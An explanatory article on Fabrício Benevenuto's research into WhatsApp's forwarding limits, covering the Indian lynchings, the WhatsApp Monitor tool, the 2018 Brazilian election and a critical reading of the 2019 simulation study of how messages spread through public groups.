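# Fabrício Benevenuto's research on whether WhatsApp forwarding limits curb misinformation

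## Why WhatsApp limited forwarding, and what Benevenuto had asked for

Fabrício Benevenuto is a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG) in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, who studies misinformation on social media, including the effect of WhatsApp's forwarding limit. WhatsApp, a messaging app owned by Facebook (now Meta), limits how many chats, individual or group, a user can forward a message to at one time. It lowered this limit in July 2018, after a series of lynchings in India, and again in January 2019, three months after Benevenuto had publicly asked for a lower limit in Brazil. In September 2019, he and four co-authors tested the limit by simulation in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019). They found that it delays a message but does not keep highly viral content from spreading through groups that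 anyone can join.

### How a message travels on WhatsApp

WhatsApp users can forward a message they have received to other chats. A separate function, broadcast, sends one message to a saved list of up to 256 contacts. Users can also post in groups, which at the time could have up to 256 members.

Most WhatsApp groups are private. An administrator adds each new member, and the members are usually relatives, friends or people from work. A public group is open to anyone with its invitation link, which organisers often post on a website or social media, and its members are mostly strangers. Melo and colleagues argue that public groups therefore act as shortcuts, because a message posted in one can reach a distant part of the social network without passing through a long chain of acquaintances. They cite a survey in which 76% of Brazilian WhatsApp users belonged to groups and 58% to groups that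 included people they did not know.

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, which means that only the recipients' phones can unscramble them and the company cannot read them. This rules out ordinary content moderation, in which a platform's staff or software look through posts, remove false ones and attach warnings to doubtful ones. The Daily Mirror (2019) reported that neither fact-checkers nor WhatsApp itself can see conversations in groups of hundreds of people. Researchers have the same problem. In *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?*, Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020), including Benevenuto, give encryption as the reason misinformation on WhatsApp is so hard to track at scale.

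The company could still change the functions through which messages spread. A forwarding limit works without anyone reading the messages, so it doesn't affect the encryption. For the same reason, it slows birthday greetings as much as false rumours.

### The lynchings in India and the first limits

India was WhatsApp's largest market, with about 200 million users. In the spring and summer of 2018, messages warning of child kidnappers circulated there, often with local details added or with real videos under false captions. Crowds attacked strangers they took for the kidnappers. In one of the worst cases, on 1 July, a crowd in the Dhule district of Maharashtra killed five men after such rumours. Almost none of the places where lynchings happened had a recorded child abduction in the previous three months.

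Death counts vary because the Indian government kept no statistics on lynchings. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported more than 20 people killed in two months, while the Indian fact-checking site BOOM counted 24 in the first seven months of 2018. BOOM wrote that WhatsApp messages had "allegedly" fuelled the rumours. It was right to be cautious, since rumours also spread by word of mouth, and in some cases instigators seem to have used the fear of kidnappers to settle old scores. Still, the messages were the part of the problem that the government could hold a company responsible for.

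India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology wrote to WhatsApp on 2 July. In its reply, which the technology site Gadgets 360 published, the company called itself "horrified" and described a strategy of giving users more control and information while acting against misuse. WhatsApp began labelling forwarded messages so recipients could see that the sender had not written them. On 17 July the Supreme Court condemned the lynchings and asked the government to draft a law against them. Two days later the ministry sent a second notice, warning that WhatsApp could face legal action for abetting the violence if it stayed a "mute spectator".

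On the same day, 19 July 2018, WhatsApp announced a test of forwarding limits. Until then a user could forward a message to up to 256 recipients, according to MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (2020). In its announcement, *More changes to forwarding* (2018), WhatsApp set the limit for India at five chats and removed the quick forward button beside photos and videos. It gave no number for the rest of the world, but a spokesperson told Poynter (2018), the website of an American journalism institute, that the limit there would be 20.

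In its announcement, WhatsApp wrote that Indians forwarded more messages, photos and videos than people in any other country, and that it wanted the app to remain a private messaging service. It did not mention the killings or misinformation. The timing still suggests that government pressure played a part, and Time described the limits as partly a response to official demands.

### Benevenuto and WhatsApp Monitor

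Benevenuto studied advertising on Facebook before he turned to WhatsApp. He took his doctorate at UFMG in 2010 and then taught at the Federal University of Ouro Preto, where he started a study group on social networks. His essay *Propagandas nas redes sociais e o problema da desinformação* (2020) ("Advertising on social networks and the problem of disinformation") describes the mood of those years as euphoric. Protesters in the Arab Spring had organised online, and his students worked on influence, marketing and how information spreads. Their interests later shifted to spam and then to bots. The American presidential election of 2016 ended the euphoria, and he spent a sabbatical at a Max Planck institute in Germany working out how advertisers could abuse Facebook's tools.

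He and his students then planned a defence for Brazil's October 2018 elections. More than 2,000 volunteers installed a browser plug-in that sent the political advertisements they saw on Facebook to a public database. The plug-in became part of a larger project at UFMG, Eleições Sem Fake ("Elections Without Fakes"). LATINNO's *Elections without Fakes*, an entry in a database of democratic innovations, lists six tools in the project, including one for detecting bots behind trending hashtags and one for comparing how outlets cover the same event. The best known was WhatsApp Monitor.

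WhatsApp Monitor gets around encryption by collecting messages that researchers receive as group members. Benevenuto told Poynter (2018) that his team searched the web for invitation links to public groups, mostly by looking for politicians' names, and manually removed the groups that were not political. The researchers then joined the rest using five phones, each with its own number, and downloaded everything that members posted.

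Counting shares was harder because, as Silva, Kansaon and colleagues note in *Monitor de WhatsApp 2.0*, Facebook and Twitter show how many times a post has been shared, while WhatsApp has no link between copies of a message. The system therefore has to recognise when the same picture appears in different groups. Melo, Messias and colleagues (2019) describe the method in *WhatsApp Monitor*. The system computes a perceptual hash for each image, a short code based on how the picture looks, so that copies of an image share the same code. For audio and video it compares checksums, which match only if the files are identical. This is usually good enough because people tend to pass on such files unaltered. The system then ranks each day's images, videos, audio messages, links and longer texts by number of shares.

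A journalist who logs in sees what is spreading that day and in which groups, and can search Google for other places an image has appeared. More than a hundred journalists and three fact-checking agencies had access during the 2018 campaign. The team restricted the accounts and did not disclose phone numbers.

The tool gives a view of political groups that their organisers have advertised. It covers no private groups and only a small part of the public ones; "there are thousands of groups", Benevenuto told Poynter. But before it existed, fact-checkers in Brazil depended on readers to send in anything that looked suspicious. This gave them examples without showing how widely each one had spread.

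### Three requests before the Brazilian vote

Cristina Tardáguila, then director of Agência Lupa, was one of those fact-checkers. WhatsApp had some 120 million users in Brazil, a country of about 200 million people, and 44 percent of voters used it to find political information, according to polling cited in Nieman Lab's *What to know about WhatsApp in Brazil ahead of Sunday's election* (2018). Lupa used WhatsApp Monitor to identify the 50 images that had appeared most often in 347 public groups between 16 August and 7 October, the day of the first round of voting, and checked each one. By Poynter's account, eight were completely false, 16 were real pictures taken out of context, four were completely true, and the other 22 fell somewhere in between.

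Lupa found four of the 50 images, or 8 percent, to be accurate. New America's *How False News Haunted the Brazilian Elections* said that 8 percent of "the most-shared information" in public groups was correct, which is a broader claim than the sample supports. Lupa had checked only images, and only the most popular ones in groups devoted to politics, so its result cannot be used to estimate how much of an ordinary Brazilian's WhatsApp traffic was false. It is good evidence that accurate images were rare among those that spread most widely in these groups. Both left-wing and right-wing groups shared misleading material.

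On 17 October 2018, with the second round eleven days off, Tardáguila and Benevenuto published these findings in an opinion article in The New York Times. Their co-author was Pablo Ortellado, a professor at the University of São Paulo who runs a research group on public policy and access to information. Tardáguila told Poynter that WhatsApp had declined to comment each time she approached it, and that they had therefore gone "to the biggest megaphone in the world". The article asked WhatsApp for three changes, to last until the vote on 28 October:

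- Lower the forwarding limit in Brazil from 20 chats to five, as in India.
- Cut the number of contacts to whom a user could broadcast a message, which stood at 256.
- Cap the size of newly created groups below 256 members, leaving existing groups as they were.

Benevenuto and his co-authors made the second request because broadcasting let a small, coordinated team run a large campaign. If one person broadcasts a message to 256 contacts and each of them does the same, it can reach 65,536 people in two steps without anyone pressing the forward button. That same month, the newspaper Folha de São Paulo reported that companies planned to spend millions of dollars on bulk WhatsApp messages before the vote. WhatsApp responded by banning accounts and sending cease-and-desist letters.

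Benevenuto told Poynter that the three measures were "like putting Brazil in quarantine." He had seen the same false items spread from one public group to another, and he believed that they then spread into private chats, which his tool could not monitor. Like a quarantine, the measures would restrict everyone for a while without first identifying who was spreading misinformation.

WhatsApp answered that there was not enough time. The three authors disagreed, pointing out in a passage that Nieman Lab reprinted that the company had started making adjustments in India within days. Their case is strongest for the forwarding limit, which WhatsApp had already built and only needed to lower. India is weaker evidence for the other two changes, because WhatsApp had not altered broadcasts or group sizes there. Any change that required an app update would also have reached some users late. Still, Benevenuto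 had some reason to distrust WhatsApp's answer. Earlier in the year, Facebook had said that its public database of political advertisements would not come to Brazil in time for the election, but it did.

The second round was held under the old limits, and the far-right candidate Jair Bolsonaro won. Meyer (2019), in *WhatsApp Tackling Fake News by Limiting Your Ability to Forward Messages*, noted that some people attributed his victory to false news on WhatsApp. Data from public groups show what circulated but not whether it changed anyone's vote, so they cannot settle whether those people were right.

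### Five chats for everyone

On 21 January 2019 WhatsApp extended the Indian limit to all its users. A spokesperson said that five seemed "a reasonable number to reach close friends while helping prevent abuse" (Owen, 2019). The change met the first of the three Brazilian requests, twelve weeks after the election it was meant for. Ortellado called it a "move in the right direction" and repeated the other two requests, for lower limits on broadcasts and on group size.

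He wanted more because the limit counts chats, and a chat can be a group of 256 people.

| Period | Forwarding limit | Most members reached by one forward, if every chat is a full group |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2018 | 256 chats | 65,536 |
| From July 2018, outside India | 20 chats | 5,120 |
| From July 2018 in India, from January 2019 everywhere | 5 chats | 1,280 |

These figures are upper bounds, because many groups are smaller than 256, some people belong to several of them, and the sender is a member of each. Even so, 1,280 people is far more than a handful of close friends. If one in a hundred of them, about 13 people, forwards the message to five more full groups with no members in common, the second step adds about 16,600 people. The limit also applies to each act of forwarding, not to the total that one person can send. As MIT Technology Review observed, a determined user can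 forward the message again to other chats. The limit relies on most people not making that extra effort.

The cut from 256 chats to five was still large, and it may well have stopped many messages from spreading. After its six-month test, WhatsApp reported that the limit had "significantly reduced forwarded messages around the world", but the announcement gave no figures. A fall in total forwards would also not show what happened to the few messages that spread most. A limit might reduce the spread of jokes and greetings but barely slow an alarming rumour that thousands of people are eager to pass on. Melo and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no study had examined whether WhatsApp's limits were sufficient against viral content.

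## How the 2019 study modelled the spread of a message

Melo and colleagues simulated how a message would spread under different forwarding limits. They recorded who belonged to which public WhatsApp groups, built a network from these records and let an imaginary message spread through it. Only WhatsApp could have tested its limit directly, by giving some users a different limit and comparing how far their messages travelled.

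Benevenuto wrote the paper with three colleagues at UFMG, Philipe de Freitas Melo, Carolina Coimbra Vieira and Pedro O. S. Vaz de Melo, and with Kiran Garimella of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Philipe Melo later completed a doctorate under Benevenuto. They posted the paper online in September 2019, ahead of a network science conference in Lisbon that December. It appeared with the conference's other peer-reviewed papers in *Complex Networks and Their Applications VIII* (Cherifi, Gaito and colleagues, 2019).

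### The groups

Melo and colleagues monitored public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around a national election in each country. Local community leaders or people affiliated with political parties ran most of these groups.

| | Brazil | India | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 414 | 5,839 | 217 |
| Users | 17,465 | 362,739 | 8,388 |
| Images posted | 416,000 | 810,000 | 21,000 |
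| Distinct images | 258,000 | 509,000 | 16,000 |
| Period | 15 August to 1 November 2018 | 15 March to 1 June 2019 | 15 March to 1 June 2019 |

The authors say each period runs from 60 days before election day to 15 days after it, but the dates they list match this only roughly. Indonesia, for example, voted on 17 April 2019, and more than half of its listed period falls after the vote.

For the 2019 study, the researchers collected messages with tools that Garimella and Tyson had released for others to use in *WhatsApp, Doc?* (2018). A script opens the web version of WhatsApp and joins the groups automatically. WhatsApp stores the messages in an encrypted database on the researchers' phone, but the phone also holds the key, so they can extract the key and read the messages. For each message, they kept the country, the group name, a user identifier, the time and any attached file.

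The groups were far from a random sample. Garimella and Eckles (2020), in *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups*, describe a collection of more than 5,000 Indian groups that is probably the source of the Indian data. They searched Facebook, Twitter and Google for the names of parties, religious groups and politicians, then removed irrelevant links by hand. Of the groups they joined, 24.4% belonged to the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) or to religious groups that loosely supported it, and only 5% to the main opposition party, the Indian National Congress. This may simply mean that the Congress had no coordinated WhatsApp strategy, but the researchers could not check their sample against the full set of groups because WhatsApp offers no way to search for them.

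### Matching copies of an image

Melo and colleagues tracked images, which people usually pass on unaltered, to see how a single item moves between groups. They followed the method in *(Mis)Information Dissemination in WhatsApp* (Resende, Melo and colleagues, 2019) and computed a perceptual hash for each image, the code that WhatsApp Monitor also uses to recognise copies. Counting all copies as one image reduced about 1.25 million posted images to 784,000 distinct ones.

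In his doctoral thesis, *Activism and Misinformation on WhatsApp*, Melo (2022) explains why the match has to be exact. Perceptual hashing gives similar pictures similar codes, so a researcher could also group those whose codes are merely close. But this could put a real picture together with a forgery that changes only a small detail. Melo shows a real picture from the 2018 Brazilian campaign beside a doctored version. With pHash, the algorithm the study used, their codes differ in two places. Average hashing, a cruder algorithm, gives both the same code, so a researcher using it would count the fake as a copy of the original.

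Melo also compared the methods on 905,671 image files. Ordinary checksums identified 4% of the files as duplicates, while pHash identified 21% and average hashing 29%. Checksums miss many copies because compression alters a file even when the picture looks the same. Requiring an exact match between pHash codes is a compromise that probably misses some copies too, which would make an image seem to spread less than it did.

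The researchers did not sort the images into true and false. Garimella and Eckles had three journalists label 2,500 images from their Indian groups, and estimated from the labels that about 13% of all image shares were misinformation and another 42% were unclear. The 2019 study's timings from real images therefore describe political images in general, and false ones may spread differently.

### The network of groups

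Melo and colleagues built the network from the membership records, not the images. They linked two groups if the groups shared at least one member, since that person could carry a message from one to the other.

| | Brazil | India | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between groups | 1,400 | 407,081 | 699 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Average path length | 3.19 | 3.17 | 3.09 |
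| Share of groups in the largest connected component | 65.2% | 92.6% | 55.3% |

The clustering coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and measures how often two groups that share members with a third also share members with each other. For comparison, the authors generated a random network with the same number of groups as the Indian one. Its coefficient was only 0.09, although it had nearly four times as many links. The Indian groups are therefore much more tightly clustered than they would be by chance.

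Average path length is the mean number of links on the shortest route between two groups. It is about three in every country, even though the Indian network has 14 times as many groups as the Brazilian one. India's groups are also far more densely connected, each sharing a member with 139 others on average, compared with about seven in Brazil and six in Indonesia. Melo and colleagues printed half the Indian figure, 69.71, apparently because they counted each link for only one of the two groups it joins. Melo gives the correct number in his thesis.

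A small minority of users provides most of these links. Four of the 2019 paper's five authors had already studied Brazilian political groups in a forerunner by Vieira, Melo and colleagues, *O Paradoxo da Viralização de Informação Criptografada no WhatsApp* ("The paradox of encrypted information going viral on WhatsApp"). It found that more than 90% of users belonged to only one of the 364 groups monitored, while a few belonged to more than ten. In the 2019 study's Indian data, some users belonged to more than 300.

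Melo and colleagues ran their simulation only on the largest connected component in each country, meaning the largest set of groups in which a message can get from any group to any other through shared members. On the full network, no message could have reached everyone, whatever the forwarding limit, because messages cannot pass between components. This choice left out about 144 of the 414 Brazilian groups and 97 of the 217 Indonesian ones. When the researchers report that a message reached all users, they mean all users in the largest component. In reality, the omitted groups may well have been connected to the rest through private chats or through public groups that the researchers had not joined.

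### One round of the simulation

The simulation uses an SEI model, which comes from the study of epidemics and places each user in one of three states. A susceptible user has not seen the message, an exposed user has seen it but not shared it, and an infected user has shared it. Three parameters control the spread. Virality (α) is how likely a user who has seen the message is to share it, "exposition" (β) is the rate at which exposed users become infected, and the forward limit (φ) is the maximum number of groups to which one user can pass the message.

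In outline, the simulation works like this:

1. The program picks one user at random and marks that user as infected.
2. This user posts the message in their groups, up to a maximum of φ groups.
3. Every susceptible member of those groups becomes exposed. The model assumes that all of them see the message.
4. Each exposed user has a certain probability of becoming infected and sharing the message too.
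5. The new sharers post it in their own groups, and the process repeats until every user is infected.

Each repetition is called an iteration. Melo and colleagues tested three values of the forwarding limit φ: 5, the limit in force in 2019; 20, the earlier limit outside India; and 256, the limit for broadcasts. They set both α and β to 0.1 in most runs, and varied α from 0.001 to 1 in one experiment.

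Suppose a sharer belongs to eight groups, each with 100 other members, and none of those members is in more than one of the groups. If φ is 5, the sharer can post in only five groups, which exposes 500 people. With a one-in-ten chance of infection, about 50 of them go on to share the message. The 300 people in the other three groups can still see it later if a chain of shares from one of the new sharers reaches their groups. If φ is 20 or 256, the sharer posts in all eight groups, which exposes 800 people and produces about 80 new sharers.

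For this user, the lower limit cuts the first round by three-eighths. It changes nothing for a user in five groups or fewer, who can post in all of them anyway. The paper also leaves open whether a sharer who has reached the limit can post in the remaining groups in a later iteration, as a WhatsApp user can by forwarding the message again.

Vieira and colleagues had treated the limit more crudely in the forerunner to this study. Their model had only two states, susceptible and infected, and ran on an artificial network of 10,000 users. It represented the limit as a penalty on the overall transmission rate, and the penalty grew with the share of users who had more contacts than the limit allowed. The 2019 model applies the limit to each sharer and uses real membership records. But its network contains only public political groups, so it leaves out the groups of friends and family that the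 artificial network simulated.

### What α and β stand for

α and β are hard to tell apart in the 2019 paper. Melo and colleagues define α as "the probability of an exposed user to share the content" and β as the probability that an exposed user becomes infected. An infected user is by definition one who has shared the message, so both definitions describe the same step. In the version for the conference proceedings, Melo and colleagues redefined α as the probability that an infected user shares the message with neighbours, but their description of the simulation still applies α to exposed users.

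Melo repeats the later definition in his thesis and adds three equations, which the 2019 paper does not have:

dS/dt = −βIS

dE/dt = βIS − αE

dI/dt = αE

S, E and I stand for the susceptible, exposed and infected users, and each equation gives the rate at which one group grows or shrinks. The term βIS is the rate at which susceptible users become exposed, which increases with the number of infected users who can spread the message and the number of susceptible users left to receive it. The term αE is the rate at which exposed users become infected. Infected users never leave that group, so their share can only rise, and Melo notes that it eventually reaches 100%.

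In the equations, α governs the step from seeing the message to sharing it. The text of the thesis in effect swaps α and β, so that β governs that step and α governs how readily infected users pass the message on. The equations fit the name "virality" better, since a viral message is one that people who see it tend to share.

Swapping the labels makes no difference in the runs where both parameters are 0.1, but the message spreads more slowly if the program applies both probabilities instead of one. In the example above, about 50 of the 500 exposed users become infected. If each of them then has a one-in-ten chance of posting the message in a given iteration, about five post it in the next one. The written descriptions allow either reading. The ambiguity also affects the experiment that varies α alone, because a higher α could mean that more people decide to share or that those who have decided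 share sooner.

The equations summarise how users move between the three states, treating them as one population in which anyone can pass the message to anyone else. They include neither the groups nor the forward limit φ, so the effect of a forwarding limit can come only from the simulation, where each sharer has a particular set of groups.

### Adding a lifetime and real time

The basic model doesn't account for users losing interest in a message, so Melo and colleagues added a maximum lifetime, the number of iterations after which all spreading stops. They kept φ at 5 and both α and β at 0.1, ran the simulation with increasingly long lifetimes, and recorded how many users the message had exposed and infected by the end of each run. In his thesis, Melo describes the lifetime as representing fading virality, with a short lifetime standing for a message that people tire of quickly.

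An iteration has no fixed length, however, so 100 iterations could represent an hour or a month. The second extension therefore makes each iteration one minute long and has every infected user wait before posting. The authors tried three ways of choosing the wait. The simplest draws a random time between one minute and one day, with every value equally likely, and uses no data from WhatsApp.

The model also draws on the gaps between successive posts of the same image in each country's groups. Melo and colleagues measured these gaps for the roughly 150,000 images that appeared at least twice. In India more than half of the gaps were ten minutes or shorter, compared with about 20% in Brazil and Indonesia. They checked the Indian data by hand and found more automated, spam-like posting, so the Indian gaps partly reflect how fast software posts. The gaps also only approximate how long a person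 waits before forwarding, because the data do not show who received an image from whom.

The last method, "group time", makes each wait depend on how far the message has already spread. The program draws the wait from the times that real images took to spread that far. Early waits are shorter than later ones because an image usually takes less time to reach two groups than to reach 100.

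## What the simulations show about delaying and stopping a message

A forwarding limit could delay a message, so that people receive it later, or contain it, so that many people never receive it. Delay alone can be useful because it gives fact-checkers time to respond, and a false story about a candidate does less damage if it arrives after the vote. In Melo and colleagues' simulations, limits delayed messages, sometimes greatly, but did not contain them. The finding about delay is more informative because their basic model could not have produced containment under any limit.

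### How much a limit slows a message

Melo and colleagues first compared forwarding limits of 5, 20 and 256 groups, with α and β both at 0.1. In all three countries, the message could reach the whole network within about 60 iterations at every limit. Lower limits slowed the spread slightly, but the number of people who had seen the message rose very fast in every run.

The differences were larger when the authors varied α from 0.001 to 1 and measured how long the message took to infect every user. In their results, they write that limits slow the spread about tenfold at any virality. In their conclusion, they write that a limit of five delays the spread by "up to two orders of magnitude", or a hundredfold, compared with a limit of 256. Both statements could be true if tenfold is typical and a hundredfold is the extreme, but the authors don't say which country or virality produced the larger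 figure.

The same limits slow a message "slightly" in one experiment and tenfold in another, probably because the second experiment measures how long the message takes to reach the last user. Suppose a group shares only one member with the rest of the network, and that person belongs to 50 groups. Under a limit of five, the message may take a long time to reach that group, while most other people get it almost as early as before. The tenfold figure is therefore a poor guide to the delay a typical user would experience.

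### Why the limit mattered mainly in India

A forwarding limit affects only users who belong to more groups than it lets them forward to. In his thesis, Melo uses this to explain why limits of 5, 20 and 256 produced widely different results in India but similar results elsewhere. Almost no one in the Brazilian and Indonesian data belonged to more than 20 groups, so limits of 20 and 256 gave nearly the same result. Few belonged to more than five. Melo calls the effect on these networks minor, which is hard to reconcile with the 2019 paper's claim that limits slow spread tenfold at any virality, unless that claim is about India.

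Some of the contrast may come from how the researchers collected the data. They monitored far more groups in India than in the other two countries, and the model includes only the groups they monitored. A Brazilian activist might have belonged to 30 political groups, of which the researchers had joined four. Under a limit of five, the simulation would let this person forward a message to all four at once, although the real limit would have prevented them from forwarding it to all 30 at once. The simulation may therefore understate the delay in Brazil and Indonesia.

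Melo also tested a limit of one (φ = 1), which is Telegram's limit and, since 2020, WhatsApp's limit for messages that have already passed through a long chain of forwards. This limit substantially lengthened the time to infect everyone in every network, though the message still reached everyone eventually. Most users belong to a single group and would hardly notice the limit, but it slows down those who link one group to another.

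Group size matters too. Melo ran the same comparison on 49 Brazilian Telegram groups with 62,836 users and found no significant difference between the limits, because a single post in a very large group exposes thousands of people at once. Vieira and colleagues found in an earlier simulation that filling every public-type group to WhatsApp's maximum of 256 members cut the time to reach everyone by almost half. This gives some support to Benevenuto's 2018 request for smaller groups as well as a lower forwarding limit.

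### Short-lived messages and real time

If people lose interest in a message, delay can turn into containment, because a slow message may die out before it has reached everyone. The runs with a maximum lifetime come closest to testing this. With a limit of five and α and β at 0.1, Melo and colleagues found the following in all three countries:

- At around 50 iterations, many users had seen the message but not yet shared it.
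- A message that lasted 100 iterations exposed more than half of the users.
- A message that lasted 150 iterations usually infected almost all of them.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the first experiment, in which a message with the same settings covered the network in about 60 iterations. The authors do not explain the difference, but chance may account for some of it, because each point in the lifetime experiment is a single simulation that starts from a random user. The iteration counts are best treated as approximate.

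A bigger gap is that the authors ran the lifetime version only with a limit of five, so they did not check whether a message that lasts 50 iterations reaches fewer people under that limit than under 20 or 256. That comparison would have shown whether the limit can contain messages that people soon tire of. Most messages are probably like this, since 80% of the images that appeared at least twice in the data lasted no more than two days.

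The real-time version, in which each iteration is a minute and sharers wait before posting, used the same settings. The clearest results were these:

| Country | How the model chose the wait | Result |
|---|---|---|
| India | Gaps between real posts of the same image | 60% of users exposed within 200 minutes |
| Brazil | Time real images took to spread equally far | About half of users infected within two days |
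| Indonesia | All three methods, with similar results | More than two weeks to infect over 80% of users |

The message reached most of the network within a month under every method. Melo and colleagues concluded that in India even an image with a two-day lifespan could infect half of the users in public groups.

The settings make these times short. In this version, 0.1 is the chance of sharing per minute. If users who have seen the message face that chance again every minute, half of them decide to share within seven minutes and 99% within 45 minutes. Hardly any real message is shared so readily. The Indian waiting times also partly reflect automated posting, and the Brazilian ones date from 2018, when the limit in Brazil was 20. The results show how fast a message could spread under a limit of five if almost everyone were willing to pass it on. The authors did not repeat these runs with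 other limits either, so the runs do not measure how much the limit slowed the message.

### Whether a limit can stop a message

In the basic model, no one ignores the message for good, deletes it or gets bored of it. *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007), a physics review, reports that the simplest model of this kind, which has only susceptible and infected states, has no threshold below which an infection dies out, and everyone is eventually infected. Adding an exposed state that everyone eventually leaves only delays this. Every user therefore ends up sharing the message, and a limit of one, five or 256 can change only how long that takes.

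Because the model assumes that a limit can't stop a message, the simulations can't be evidence for that claim. The assumption is also unrealistic. *Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread* (2026) criticises even a standard model with recovery for predicting near-universal exposure, since real misinformation often spreads slowly and reaches only some people.

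In the abstract of the version they posted online, Melo and colleagues call the limits ineffective in blocking misinformation "when the content has a high viral nature". They omit this condition from the abstract of the conference version. The condition makes sense only as a statement about speed, because in the basic model a message with a virality of 0.001 also reaches everyone, just much later.

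The answer can be different if each person gets only one chance to share, as a simple calculation that is not in the paper shows. The calculation uses a rule for this kind of spread from University of Cambridge lecture slides, which multiplies the number of people each sharer reaches by the probability that each of them shares in turn. If the result is below 1, each round of sharing is on average smaller than the last and the message dies out, while above 1 it may keep spreading.

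If everyone who shares a message posts it in five full groups with no other members in common, each sharer sends it to 1,275 people, 255 in each group. The message then dies out only if fewer than about 1 in 1,275 recipients share it. The table gives the corresponding threshold for other forwarding limits, and for groups of six people, which Vieira and colleagues report as the typical size in Brazil.

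| Forwarding limit | Threshold with full groups of 256 | Threshold with groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 in 65,280 | 1 in 1,280 |
| 20 | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 100 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,275 | 1 in 25 |
| 1 | 1 in 255 | 1 in 5 |

The authors' pessimism is well founded for full public groups, where a limit of five would not stop an alarming rumour even if only one recipient in a thousand passed it on. In small groups, the limit could stop a message. If 2% of recipients share it, each sharer produces an average of two more under a limit of 20 but only 0.5 under a limit of five, so the message dies out under the lower limit.

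The calculation ignores that real groups overlap, which wastes some of the posts, and that most people forward a message to fewer chats than they could. But it also leaves out the few very well-connected people who can keep a rumour spreading even when most recipients ignore it. *Theory of Rumour Spreading in Complex Social Networks* (2008) found a clear threshold in random networks, but one that almost vanishes in very large networks with such hubs. The Indian users who belonged to hundreds of groups are hubs like these. A forwarding limit restricts them most, at least if they do not forward the message again.

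A limit might also improve the messages people receive without stopping any of them. *Learning through the Grapevine* (2018) presents a mathematical model of messages that can change as people pass them on. In the model, restricting how many people each person tells can raise the share of true messages when the length of the chains cannot be capped. In one example with chains of nine or ten steps, the best limit was five people. Such a limit helps less against doctored images, which are false from the start and usually travel unaltered.

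### Fact-checking as recovery

Melo says he left recovery out of the basic model because he had no evidence that users "recover" from sharing misinformation. But in his thesis he also tested a SEIR model, which adds recovery as a fourth state and treats fact-checking like a vaccine. In each iteration, every user has a probability r of recovering, after which the message can no longer expose or infect them. Melo kept α at 0.1 and the forwarding limit at five, and tried recovery rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

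Even the lowest recovery rate kept the message from infecting everyone. At the highest, where recovery is as likely as sharing, far fewer users became infected and the spread soon stopped. Melo concluded that fact-checks can be very effective if they spread about as readily as the false content. He had some reason to think they could arrive in time, since Reis and colleagues had found that fact-checkers had already debunked more than 40% of the misinformation shared in WhatsApp groups.

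The experiment confirms that the rumour reaches everyone in the basic model only because users in that model never recover. It is weaker evidence about fact-checking, because the program gives every user the same chance of recovery, including people who have not seen the rumour. This is as if a correction reached a random tenth of the population in each iteration, which would make about 90% of users immune after 22 iterations. A real correction has to travel through the same groups as the rumour, and their members often do less to spread it.

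Melo did not vary the forwarding limit in either the lifetime version or the SEIR version. In the SEIR version, which includes recovery, a slower message should infect fewer people, because more of them become immune before it arrives. Running either version with limits of 20 and 256 would have shown how many infections a limit of five prevents.

### Public groups as a stand-in for WhatsApp

The network contains only public political groups, while most WhatsApp conversations are private. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this as a key limitation, but argue that public groups are central to misinformation campaigns and that members carry false content from them into private chats. They cite automated tools that flood such groups with political messages, and a fact-checking agency's finding that only 10% of 61 widely shared images were true. They also argue that their results are a "lower bound"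 on how far messages can spread, because the full WhatsApp network contains all of these connections and many more.

Private chats can only add routes between people, so the second argument is right about connections. But that doesn't make the simulated spread a minimum, because the model also exaggerates the spread by assuming that every member of a group sees every message and that everyone eventually shares it.

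The argument also doesn't apply to the effect of the limit, which the study set out to measure. In the earlier simulation by Vieira and colleagues, forwarding limits slowed the message much more when the network included groups of friends and family, and made almost no difference with public-type groups alone. In their model, many more users in the friend and family groups had more contacts than the limit allowed. They modeled the limit crudely, and the message still reached everyone eventually. But the result suggests that a study of public groups alone will underestimate how much a limit delays messages on WhatsApp as a whole. The small-group thresholds above suggest the same about containment.

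### Whether sharing means believing

Melo and colleagues count a user as infected once the user shares a message, because sharing "indicates a degree of belief". Some evidence supports this. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (2024) found that many people who spread misinformation in Colombia seemed to believe it. In *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, a study of Chinese readers, people were less willing to share false claims they had correctly rejected.

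But people also share things they doubt or have not thought about. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* reviews experiments in which participants asked to judge headlines were often good at telling true from false. When asked what they would share, they were influenced much more by whether a headline suited their politics than by whether it was true. *No one is immune to misinformation* surveyed subscribers to a fact-checking newsletter about why they had shared information they were unsure of. About 38% wanted a second opinion on it, and 12% found it entertaining. In *Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan* (2025), participants described a moral duty to warn others of possible danger, which they put ahead of being certain.

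None of this changes the simulated spread, since a rumour travels just as well when the sender adds "is this true?", but it does change what the results mean. When every user in a network is infected, everyone has passed the message on, but many of them may not believe it. The SEIR version is also weaker, because it assumes that a fact-check stops people from sharing. A correction may do little to stop someone who shares a story because it helps their party.

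### A temporary quarantine

Melo and colleagues did not expect a general limit to be enough, so they proposed that WhatsApp temporarily restrict forwarding and broadcasting for suspect users and suspect content, especially during elections. Benevenuto had used the word "quarantine" in 2018 for measures that would have covered all of Brazil, whereas the new proposal would apply only to particular accounts and messages. Melo and colleagues based it on the lifetime runs, where at around 50 iterations many users had seen the message but not yet shared it. They argued that WhatsApp could prevent most later infections by disabling forwarding for that message at this point.

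They did not simulate the quarantine, and they do not explain how WhatsApp would decide who or what was suspect when it cannot read the messages. *Control of Harmful Information Spreading on Adaptive Higher-Order Networks via Group Dissolution* (2026) models a harsher measure, in which a platform breaks up groups to stop harmful content. This eradicated the content only within a certain range of infection rates, and only if the platform broke up groups faster than a critical rate, which suggests that weak enforcement might fail. Breaking up groups worked less well when users tended to form new ties with people like themselves, as members of political groups may well do.

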